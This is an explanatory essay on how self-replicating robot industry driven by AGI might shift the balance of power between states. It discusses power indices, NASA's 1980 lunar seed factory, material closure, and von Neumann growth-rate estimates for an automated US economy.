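# Self-replicating robot industry and the balance of power between states

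## What makes a state powerful, and what self-replicating industry would change

Self-replicating industry is a set of machines, mines, power plants and factories that together can produce another such set without human labour. No single robot has to copy itself. One plant might wind motors while another smelts the copper for them. Nobody has built such a set, but the idea has gained attention because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. AGI could probably also operate robots, which could then build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe this as a positive feedback loop in *The Industrial Explosion*, and suggest that the early machines may specialise in making more machines because that would be the most valuable task.

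In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes the strongest claim about how self-replicating industry would change the ranking of states. He argues that a small state whose industry runs without human workers could heavily outgun a rival that has many times its population but no such industry. Military power depends on industrial capacity, and he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. It would need no defence workers to build the weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, and many countries have enough raw materials to supply it. This comparison assumes that only one of the two states has self-replicating industry. If both had it, the comparison would be less favourable to the small state.

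Hammes (2018) made part of this argument earlier in *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, predicting that robotics, 3D printing and AI would wipe out the advantage of regions with cheap labour and spread military power to smaller entities. By his figures, a robot in electronics manufacturing already cost about $4 an hour to run in 2015, the same as a Chinese worker. Binder's claim is about the quantity of labour rather than its price, since in his scenario a country can manufacture as many robot workers as its factories can build.

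### Measures of national power

Whether Binder is right depends partly on what makes a state powerful, which scholars of international relations dispute. Mearsheimer (2001), in *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, separates military power, the forces a state actually has, from latent power, the population and wealth it can draw on to build them. He writes that "states with small populations cannot be great powers," because great powers need big armies and only a large population can produce great wealth. In his view, Israel, with 6 million people when he wrote, and Sweden, with 8.9 million, could not rank as great powers beside Russia, China and the United States.

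When Mearsheimer measures latent power, however, he leaves population out. For 1816 to 1960 he gives equal weight to a state's iron and steel production and its energy consumption, and after 1960 he uses gross national product. He argues that wealth already captures population, because a state must have many people to become very rich. Self-replicating industry would break this link. A state of 8 million people with an enormous stock of robots would score very high on steel and energy, but the score would no longer indicate how many soldiers it could raise. His second reason for thinking small states cannot be great powers, that they cannot become rich enough, would therefore fail, but his first, that they cannot raise large enough armies, would hold until machines could also replace soldiers.

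The best-known index keeps people in the sum explicitly. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that covers 1816 to 2022, records six quantities for every state: total population, urban population, military personnel, military expenditure, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) converts each into a share of the world total and takes the average:

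CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Three of the index's six indicators count people. Suppose a state has 0.1% of the world's people, city-dwellers and soldiers, but its robots give it 20% of the world's steel production, energy use and military spending. Its score is (3 × 0.1% + 3 × 20%) / 6, or about 10%, half its share of the three indicators that don't count people. Even if it produced all the world's steel, used all the energy and did all the military spending, its score could not rise much above 50%. This ceiling comes from the choice of indicators and is not evidence that a state with so few people would be weak.

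Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, objects to all gross measures of this kind. A large population produces a lot, but some of that output goes to feeding and policing people and caring for the sick and old, so it can't be used against a rival. He proposes measuring net resources, a country's assets minus its liabilities, and concludes that gross measures overstate China's power. A common proxy for net resources is gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by GDP per head. With output Y and population N, this equals Y²/N, so if two states have equal output, the one with a tenth of the people scores ten times as high.

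This measure would rate a small state with many robots as very powerful, and would probably overstate its power. Robots don't need pensions, but they wear out, and they need electricity and computer chips. GDP counts output before subtracting wear, so the measure would miss a large part of the cost of a machine workforce. A proper account of net resources would subtract that cost and treat output that goes back into new factories as unavailable, at least until the state switches from building factories to building weapons.

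Any measure in money has a further problem. Binder declines to convert his results into GDP because the prices behind the conversion would collapse once machines made nearly everything. Money measures can mislead even in ordinary times. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP rose 89% overnight in 2014, when its statisticians updated their method, and that no serious scholar thought the country had become almost twice as powerful. Physical measures such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours are steadier. Mearsheimer stopped using steel as an indicator because its role in the leading economies shrank after about 1970. But an economy that grew by copying itself would consist largely of machinery and metal production, so the old industrial indicators might regain some of their meaning.

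Kitchen would reject the search for a single measure of power. He argues that the weights in such indices are essentially arbitrary and that most kinds of power do not convert into other kinds. A surplus of steel, for example, does not produce a diplomatic settlement. He also warns against confusing power with the resources that produce it. Some of the best evidence for that warning comes from Mearsheimer, who does believe in measuring resources. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain held close to 70% of the wealth of Europe's great powers but posed no serious threat to France or Russia, because it saw no use in a large army that would have had to cross the Channel. In 1942 Germany had more than three times the economic might of the Soviet Union, yet Soviet factories built 24,446 tanks that year and German factories built 9,200. Industrial output is therefore a reason to expect military strength,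 but an unreliable guide to how much. Binder's claim is well supported on industrial output but has to assume much of what it says about military strength.

### Why labour limits industry now

A country that wants more industry today can build more factories, but it soon runs out of people to work in them. In a standard textbook formula, output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (machines, buildings, power lines) and L is labour. If K doubles but L stays fixed, output rises by only 26%, whereas doubling both would double it.

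Nobody can order a doubling of L, the supply of labor. A new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and parents decide whether to have the child. Immigration is faster, but it moves workers between countries without adding to the world's total. Binder points out that this is why rich economies put so little of their output into growth. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If they saved more, the money would mostly buy machines that stood idle for lack of workers.

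Robot workers would be manufactured, and Binder's technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) forecasts that a mass-produced humanoid would cost $30,000, because its parts resemble those of a car. If it did the work of a person who costs $30 an hour and ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would produce about $260,000 of value annually and pay for itself in six weeks. Humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000, the payback time would be about fourteen months, which is still very short compared with twenty years. The calculation's weaker assumption is that the robot matches a person hour for hour, which amounts to assuming AGI in physical form.

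With self-replicating industry, labor (L) becomes a kind of capital (K), because a factory can make the robot workers for the next factory. The formula then has no fixed term, so doubling every input doubles output. Saving becomes worthwhile on a larger scale than ever before, and growth is limited by the time the whole set of machines takes to produce an equivalent set.

### Exponential growth and rank

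A quantity grows exponentially when it increases in proportion to its own size. If it starts at A and grows at a continuous rate g per year, it equals A × e^(gt) after t years and doubles every 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years. A quantity that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 0.69, or an increase of 100% from one year to the next. The table starts both quantities at 1.

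| Year | Growing 3% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 32 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 128 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1,024 |

After ten years, the economy growing at 3% a year is a third larger, and the one doubling every year is a thousand times larger. The table covers only the case in which one state has self-replicating industry and the other does not. In that case, self-replicating industry would overturn the ranking of states. An economy that doubled yearly would pass a rival eight times its size during the fourth year if the rival kept growing at 3%.

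If both states grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. After t years it is A × e^(gt) divided by B × e^(gt), and the growth terms cancel to leave A/B, the starting ratio. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. At equal growth rates, the United States stays eight times larger whether the two economies double every thirty years, roughly as they have in recent history, or every year.

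The absolute gap does widen. If Britain begins at 1 and the United States at 8, ten doublings take them to 1,024 and 8,192, and the gap grows from 7 to 7,168. It is not obvious whether that leaves Britain worse off. Kitchen observes that rank matters in some domains, while in others the size of the gap or the distance from the frontier matters. A Britain a thousand times larger might be able to make an invader's losses far too high to justify an attack, but it would still not have overtaken anyone.

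States have overtaken one another before because something made their growth unequal. In 1830 France had about two and a half times the population of Prussia. By 1913 a united Germany had 1.7 times as many people as France and, on Mearsheimer's steel-and-energy measure, about three times the wealth. He attributes this partly to faster German industrialisation but mainly to population, which grew through a higher birthrate and the territory that Bismarck added. Britain gained by industrialising early, and its share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Forethought. Robots would lift a small state past a large one only if there were a comparable inequality, such as an earlier start (with yearly doubling, a two-year lead would mean four times as much industry), a persistently faster growth rate, or a larger rival that hits some limit sooner.

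### People, skills and raw materials

The claim that robots would let small states overcome their small size involves three limits, which robots would affect differently.

Population is the limit on state power that self-replicating robots would affect most directly, provided that automation is complete. Binder considers an economy in which humans must still do one task in twenty. He reasons that production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, since workers released from the other nineteen tasks could move to the last. This is reassuring about growth, but less so about the ranking of states. A country with 3 million workers and a country with 60 million could each grow twentyfold, but the ratio between them would still be one to twenty, the same as the ratio of their workforces. The size of a workforce would become irrelevant only with full automation. Binder expects that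 the remaining tasks would probably be automated before production reached its ceiling. He may well be right, but the small state depends on this much more than the large one does.

Training workers takes time, so a country may have plenty of people but too few welders, toolmakers or process engineers. Here AI could matter more than the robot's body, because once software has learned to weld, every new robot with the right arm could start work with the same skill. The cost would shift from training to computing. Using a central estimate of the computation that matches a human brain, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that one server, at about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers, at somewhat over $3,000 each. This figure is only a rough indication, because the plausible range for the computation estimate spans four orders of magnitude.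 A state that does not develop such AI itself would also replace its shortage of skilled people with dependence on a foreign supplier for the AI, and perhaps for the chips as well.

Natural resources are a different kind of limit, because more labour cannot increase the amount of copper in the ground. Robots can only make it cheaper to dig deeper or work poorer ore. That seems to be enough for the world as a whole for a long time. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's data, so even a large rise in its cost would slow the rest of the economy very little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and that mineral depletion would lower a yearly growth rate of nearly 0.8 by only about 0.02. Oil is the exception, because building the capital for an economy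 four times as large would use up most of what remains, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth.

These results apply to an economy with access to the deposits. They show that the world's ore would last, but not that any particular country has ore. Binder says that "many countries" have enough raw material for an enormous industrial base, which is reasonable for Australia or Brazil, but some states lack these materials. Such a state can import what it needs, as Japan has long done, but its imports must grow with its industry. Unless it finds substitutes or recycles far more, a country that imports all its copper must double those imports each time its industry doubles, however cheap its robots have become.

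## NASA's 1980 design for a lunar factory that copies itself

How much a robot industry must import depends on its closure, the share of its parts, materials and energy that it produces itself. In 1980 a NASA study group examined closure for a factory on the Moon, where anything the factory could not make would have to arrive by rocket. The group built on the mathematician John von Neumann's work from the 1940s on how a machine could copy itself.

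### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann took up the problem of machines that reproduce in his 1948 lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*. An old objection holds that no machine can copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann solved this problem by using the description in two different ways.

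His machine consists of a constructor, a copier, a controller and a stored description, for example on a tape. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, gives a compact notation for the steps, in which d_X stands for the description of some machine X:

- The constructor A reads a description and builds the machine it describes: (A, d_X) → X.
- The copier B duplicates a description without interpreting it: (B, d_X) → d_X.
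- The controller runs A, then B, and loads the copied description into the new machine. The three units together form a machine D: (D, d_X) → (X, d_X).
- Given its own description, D produces another D that carries the same description: (D, d_D) → (D, d_D).

The infinite regress disappears because the copier can duplicate the description without interpreting it, so the description has to cover the constructor, copier and controller but not itself. The machine must both build from the description and copy it, as living cells do with DNA. As Doubrovinski points out, a constructor with its own description but no copier would build one more constructor, which could build nothing further until somebody gave it a description. A copier alone would produce endless descriptions and no machines.

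For a robot industry, the description would be its design files and control software. These cost almost nothing to copy, so nearly all the difficulty is in the constructor.

Von Neumann also imagined a physical version, a machine afloat in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the tape, and either attaches it to the growing copy or throws it back if it is the wrong one. When the copy is complete, the machine copies its tape into it and switches it on. The weakness of this model is that it relies on ready-made parts. Von Neumann noted that sufficiently complex parts would make the problem trivial. The NASA group gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot.

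### The 100-tonne seed

The group met for about ten weeks at the University of Santa Clara. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a "seed" factory of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. The factory would unfold into a disc 120 metres across and then grow outward or build separate copies.

Five paving robots would first melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots resembling front loaders would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. Chemical plants would separate the minerals and extract metals and other elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid. The fabrication section would cast parts in moulds, finish them with lasers and make electronics. Assembly robots would join the parts into machines, and mobile robots would install the new machines at the factory's edge and repair older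 ones. A canopy of solar cells, three or four metres above the floor, would power everything.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and transport vehicles | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
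| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

The group could give a single figure for the diggers and pavers, which resemble existing machines. Its estimate for the parts fabrication section, which would have to make the components of everything else, spans a factor of about 150. The power estimate ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The group rejected nuclear power for a second, larger design because a reactor would be too massive and too hard to replicate. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) instead favors nuclear fission with lunar fuel, since it would supply power through the long lunar night.

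The group chose the planned replication time of one year as a trial value, without deriving it from the design, and then estimated how much machinery could make 100 tonnes of its own components in that time. The estimate was 63 to 146 tonnes, which is consistent with a 100-tonne seed, though NASA called the individual figures "only crude estimates". The study is therefore weak evidence that an industry could double every year, because a few engineers assumed that rate and merely found no obvious contradiction.

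The year is also a working year, which the growth schedule counts as two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would be idle at night. Unpacking the seed takes the first working year, and after that the schedule has two versions.

| Calendar years | Working years | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Factories, if all build together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
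| 10 | 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 20 | 10 | 512 | 12,367 |
| 36 | 18 | 131,072 | 36,865,517 |

The slower version has 2^(T−1) factories after T working years. In the faster version, N factories together build the next one in 1/N of a working year, and it then helps build the one after. Reaching N factories therefore takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N working years. This sum grows like the natural logarithm of N, so the number of factories rises about 2.7-fold each working year and doubles in 0.69 working years, or about 17 calendar months.

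NASA said that output could reach a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but that figure is for the faster version and counts only working time. Reaching that output would take 20 calendar years, by which time the slower version would produce only about 51,000 tonnes a year. Both versions use the same machines, so the difference shows how sensitive long forecasts of exponential growth are to scheduling.

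### Matter, energy and information closure

The growth schedule assumes that the factory can make all of its own parts. NASA divided this condition into three. Matter closure means that the system can make all its materials and parts from what surrounds it. Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, so the solar canopy has to expand along with the factory. Information closure means that it can control the whole process without outside help. A lunar factory controlled by people on Earth would lack information closure even if it made all its own parts, and a country whose robots ran on another country's AI would lack it too.

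Achieving matter closure is laborious because each gap that engineers fill can open others. If the factory cannot make a valve, they add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own. Suppose the original list has n parts, and every part on it adds r new parts on average. The full list then has

n + nr + nr² + ... = n / (1 − r)

parts, provided that r is below 1. At r = 0.5 the list doubles, and at r = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. In practice one lathe can make many kinds of part, which keeps r down. The group expected the process to converge, but it did not complete it for a real factory. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

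Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that specific factories, none of them designed to replicate, could reach 90–96% closure. Engineers call the missing few percent "vitamin parts", after the substances that a body needs but cannot make. At 96% closure by mass, each new 100-tonne factory would need 4 tonnes of imports. If every factory builds one copy per generation, the imports double each time:

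| Generation | Copies built | Imports in this generation (tonnes) | Imports so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 5 | 16 | 64 | 124 |
| 10 | 512 | 2,048 | 4,092 |

This is still one twenty-fifth of what shipping complete factories would require. But higher closure only delays the growth in imports. Going from 96% to 98% halves every figure in the last two columns, and the industry's next doubling cancels the gain. To hold imports at 4 tonnes per generation, the imported share would have to halve each time the industry doubled, from 4% to 2%, then 1%, then 0.5%.

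The percentage also depends on what one counts. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns that a plant can make every part locally and still depend on powders or components from Earth. In its example, a pilot factory that produces 100 tonnes a year needs about 16 tonnes of annual deliveries to keep running, consisting of process materials equal to 10% of its output and 6.14 tonnes of other support.

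### Why the last few percent are the hardest

The usual vitamin parts are computer chips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but take heavy equipment to make. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, quote an engineer's observation that many tons of equipment yield only a few ounces of microchips. They estimate that the chip plant in the NASA design would weigh 7 tonnes. Each copy of the factory would need its own chip plant or a share in one, so a young lunar industry would do better to import its chips.

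Rare chemical elements cause a similar problem. The NASA group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of finished product. Full closure would take 2,984 kilograms of soil if the factory used the 84 elements in a mix based on American industrial consumption, and 45 kilograms if it were redesigned to use only 18 elements. In both cases, 90% closure would take between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the soil would be needed for the last 10%. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes* concludes, as NASA did, that a self-replicating system should use common minerals and simple machines, and adds that material from asteroids would allow full physical closure on the Moon.

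On Earth, large industrial systems have come close to closure with people running them. Freitas and Merkle cite Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, begun in 1918, which turned iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber into finished cars. They credit it with nearly 100% closure for parts, but it produced cars, which cannot build another car factory. A better example, which they take from another researcher, is all the factories of the United States together. Collectively, these must be able to produce more factories, since that is how the existing ones were made. Strictly, this holds only for the world economy, because American factories also contain foreign machines.

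A larger economy probably has an advantage, because a chip plant that would burden a 100-tonne factory is a small part of a continental economy. NASA said that the minimum size of a complete machine economy "remains unknown", and for a small country it may be the most important number in the subject.

### Metzger's alternative: raise closure over generations

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016), Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues propose starting with machines that cannot replicate themselves. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and power equipment. People on Earth would steer the robots at first.

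The first set of machines builds a second set from crude, weak alloys, so the second set must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations make better metals, then plastics, then simple electronics, and finally the equipment for making chips. The model's target for the share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90% in generation three to 95% in generation four, 99% in five and 100% in six. The process takes about 20 years, although the main runs of the model space the generations only two years apart.

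Metzger and colleagues compare two ways for a lunar industry to reach closure, the point at which it can make everything it needs. If the industry grows as fast as it can, Earth has to send a total of 41 tonnes, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. If it stays near 100 tonnes until closure is almost complete, Earth sends only 12 tonnes, but the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots, and is about eight years behind the faster route. The faster route needs more imports because the industry expands while it still depends on Earth for some parts. In a third run, the industry never makes its own chips, and the mass launched from Earth rises exponentially.

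The model is a spreadsheet, and some of its inputs are optimistic. Metzger and colleagues assume that each 3D printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speed, a generation could take as long as ten years. They expect casting to make up the difference, which is plausible because factories already cast metal parts in bulk. If solar power were available 40% of the time instead of 70%, growth would fall more than tenfold. The model omits the cost of developing the machines and paying the operators on Earth.

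Metzger and colleagues present their plan as an advance on the 1980 design, which they say did not attempt full closure. Freitas, who edited the NASA report, disagrees. He and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the design goal was 100% closure for materials, parts and energy, including chips. The NASA report supports their account of the goal, but it also concludes that importing the last 5–10% might be cheaper. The two plans are closer than either side suggests, and differ mainly in that Metzger and colleagues specify the order in which to close the gaps.

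### What engineers have built

The NASA group proposed developing a self-replicating factory in four phases. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy must then do the same. In Phase B, it also builds other useful products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and other industrial stock, and must make its own parts. In Phase D, it starts from ore and soil.

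Laboratory work has stayed close to the beginning of this list. The earliest physical replicators were Penrose's chains of wooden blocks and Jacobson's trains on a model railway, both mentioned in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). By 2004, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, researchers had also run autonomous replicators made of LEGO. All of these replicators assembled or linked ready-made pieces and manufactured none of their own parts.

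It is also zero for a robot that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built at Columbia University and describe in *Robotic Budding*. Its identical modules each have two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Three modules form a "trilobite" and five form a "seal". A person steers the robot towards loose modules, which snap on one after another. The new modules then fold into the shape of the parent and break away. Each body shape has done this once. Nobody has yet tested whether the offspring can repeat it, so the robot has not completed Phase A. It also lacks much of von Neumann's controller, because a person decides where it goes.

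*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) proposes comparing such machines by dividing the complexity of the whole system by that of its most complex input part. A bacterium, which builds itself from simple molecules, might score in the millions. Chirikjian puts the artificial replicators built so far in the tens or hundreds, because each of their modules contains motors and processors made in a large factory.

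Workshop machines can make more of their own parts than robots that copy themselves from ready-made modules, but they need more human help. One machine tool can make only a few of its own components. A set of about a dozen different tools can make nearly all of theirs, if people supply the metal, operate the tools and assemble the pieces. The RepRap, a 3D printer that can print some of its own parts, also needs a person to assemble the copy. Robots that could take over these human jobs would therefore matter more for self-replicating industry than another robot that assembles modules.

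### Closure and dependence on other countries

Mass is a sensible measure of closure for a lunar factory because launch costs depend on mass. For a country, it can be badly misleading. If a factory has 96% closure and a foreign supplier withholds the last 4%, including chips and bearings, the factory can't build a working copy. Existing factories could keep running until their own imported parts wore out, but growth would stop.

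Stockpiles would help less than they do in an ordinary economy. Suppose a state has stored ten times the imports it needs for its next doubling. The first three doublings use one, two and four times that amount, and the fourth needs eight, but only three remain. With yearly doubling, the stock would last a little over three years. But chips are light enough to smuggle, and a state could accept worse substitutes, growing more slowly in exchange for independence. Metzger and colleagues plan for such substitutes, and their first lunar chips would be cruder than those from Earth.

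Chirikjian regards dependence on imports as a safety feature, because a machine that needs parts it cannot make itself cannot multiply out of control. The same dependence gives a state that supplies those parts leverage over a state that buys them. China, a major producer of robot components, could use this leverage against a small country with an early lead, and so could any group of countries able to enforce a chip embargo. The leverage would weaken only as the small country learned to make the missing parts or found another supplier that its rivals could not influence.

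## The US economy without human labour: how fast it could double

NASA's study group assumed that its lunar factory would copy itself in a year. Binder calculates a copying time from statistics on the US economy, which already makes most of its own machines. His main data are input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium.

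The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all output not needed to keep running and replace worn-out equipment. This is the von Neumann growth rate, and Binder calculates it for an American economy in which machines do all the work.

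### The balance behind the calculation

The technical version, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the 2017 tables, the most recent set, and divides the economy into 398 sectors. It needs three grids of numbers, or matrices:

- A holds the inputs that production uses up. One entry is the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars.
- B holds the capital that production requires. One entry is the dollars of machine tools that a car maker must own to produce a dollar of cars per year.
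- D holds the wear. One entry is the dollars of machine tools that the car maker must replace each year, again per dollar of cars.

If x is the list of every sector's yearly output, the economy is in balance when

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is everything the economy produces, none of which goes to households or exports. On the right, Ax is what the sectors use up, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital, and gBx is what they need to expand their capital at a rate of g per year.

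The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs satisfies this balance. At any faster rate, at least one good would run short. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate. An economy with a different mix makes too much of some goods and too little of others to grow this fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that today's United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal.

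Official figures give the capital stock of only about 70 broad industries, so the model gives each of its 398 sectors the average for its group. It also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private firms depend on them. This brings the total capital stock to roughly $34 trillion.

### An example with two sectors

An imaginary economy that makes only energy and machines shows how the calculation works. Its machines wear out at 10% a year.

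| Needed for one unit of yearly output | Energy sector | Machine sector |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machines held as capital | 3 | 1 |
| Machines replaced each year | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let E be the yearly output of energy and M that of machines. Nobody stores energy as capital, so the energy balance contains only running needs:

E = 0.1E + 0.2M, which gives M = 4.5E

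The machine balance also includes wear and growth:

M = 0.1E + 0.2M + (0.1 + g)(3E + M)

Suppose the economy makes 1 unit of energy a year and therefore 4.5 machines. Running the two sectors uses up 1 machine (0.1 in the energy sector and 0.9 in the machine sector), which leaves 3.5. The sectors hold 7.5 machines as capital, and 0.75 of these wear out each year. Replacing them leaves 2.75 machines to add to the stock of 7.5, so the growth rate g is 2.75/7.5, or 0.37 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.9 years.

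No other mix gives faster growth. With 4 machines per unit of energy, some energy goes to waste and growth falls to 0.34. With 5, there isn't enough energy to make all the machines.

The result depends heavily on how much capital each sector needs. If the energy sector needed 6 machines per unit instead of 3, g would fall to 0.23 and doubling would take three years. Growth slows for the same reason in the full model when solar panels and batteries replace gas turbines.

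The size of the economy, by contrast, does not affect g. If every output in the example were a thousand times smaller, the balance would still hold with the same g. In the model, then, a small country could double as fast as a large one. But this follows from treating every industry as perfectly divisible, so the model can't be used to determine the minimum size, a question NASA left open.

### Results for the United States

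The model removes human workers from the real tables by adding two sectors, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every industry then has to buy computing to replace all its workers, and robots to replace those who do physical work. If a $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees, replacing a dollar of yearly wages for physical work takes about 10 cents' worth of robots. Computing adds about 5 cents of data-centre capital.

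Growth also depends on how many hours the factories run. The table gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets, for three cases: plants running as they do now, plants on round-the-clock wartime staffing, and plants that never stop. A robot economy would probably fall between the last two, because robots can change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but machines still have to stop to cool down.

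| Assumption | As now | Wartime staffing | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing at expected cost | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.33 (2.1 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) | 0.69 (1 year) |
| Expected cost, with costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1 year) | 1.20 (7 months) |
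| The same, with construction lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| The same, with lags and consumption | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Binder's headline doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that reinvests all its output. If people consume part of it, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

If replacing workers costs as much as expected, it slows growth very little, because robots make up only 1.4% of output, and data centres 0.5%, in the mix of industries that grows fastest. Most of the effort goes into ordinary heavy industry, with construction rising from 4.7% of output to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

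The row with tenfold costs may be a better guide to the early years. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), assume that robots will get cheaper as solar panels did, by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubles. The price of a $300,000 humanoid would then fall to roughly $30,000 after ten doublings. They assume 100,000 humanoids have been built so far, so ten doublings would bring the total to about 100 million. Even at the higher cost, the economy would double in one to two years, before accounting for lags and consumption.

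Construction lags slow growth because a half-finished factory produces nothing. With a delay of τ years, the growth term in the balance becomes g × e^(gτ) × Bx, since the economy has to supply equipment now for the size it will have grown to when that equipment starts work. In the two-sector example, a one-year delay on new machines would cut g from 0.37 to 0.28 and lengthen the doubling time from 1.9 to 2.5 years.

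The main results assume a delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even with delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy under wartime staffing would grow at a rate of 0.46 per year, doubling in a year and a half.

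Consumption has a larger effect, and it is a matter of choice. The model uses a standard formula for how much a patient society would save, in which

growth = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they grow richer. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 roughly reproduces the last row of the table. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. Binder also gives a simpler case, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Binder calls this "arguably conservative" because competition would push countries and companies to reinvest more.

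How much a country reinvests could change its rank among states. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two countries of equal size that could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. At the same rates, the country that reinvests everything would catch up in just under six years if it started with a tenth of its rival's industry. But the rival would have several years to notice, and could prevent this by consuming less.

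### Would other industrial countries grow as fast?

*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check whether American factories are unusually good at making more factories. The data for this comparison are coarser, with 45 sectors, and give an American rate of 0.54 instead of 0.61.

Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, with Japan at 0.50. These rates correspond to doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is an artefact of multinational companies booking profits there, which inflates output relative to the factories actually in the country. The United Kingdom's 0.92 appears to come from faulty data on its capital stock.

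The result is good evidence that the American figure is not a fluke, since industrial countries make steel and machinery in broadly similar ways, but it is weaker evidence that they would all keep pace with one another. When growth is this fast, countries with similar rates can still grow by very different amounts within a decade. If France really grew at 0.68 and Germany at 0.39, French industry would grow 18 times as much as German industry over ten years. That is unlikely, because much of the gap may come from how the two countries measure capital, and Germany could copy whatever methods worked better in France.

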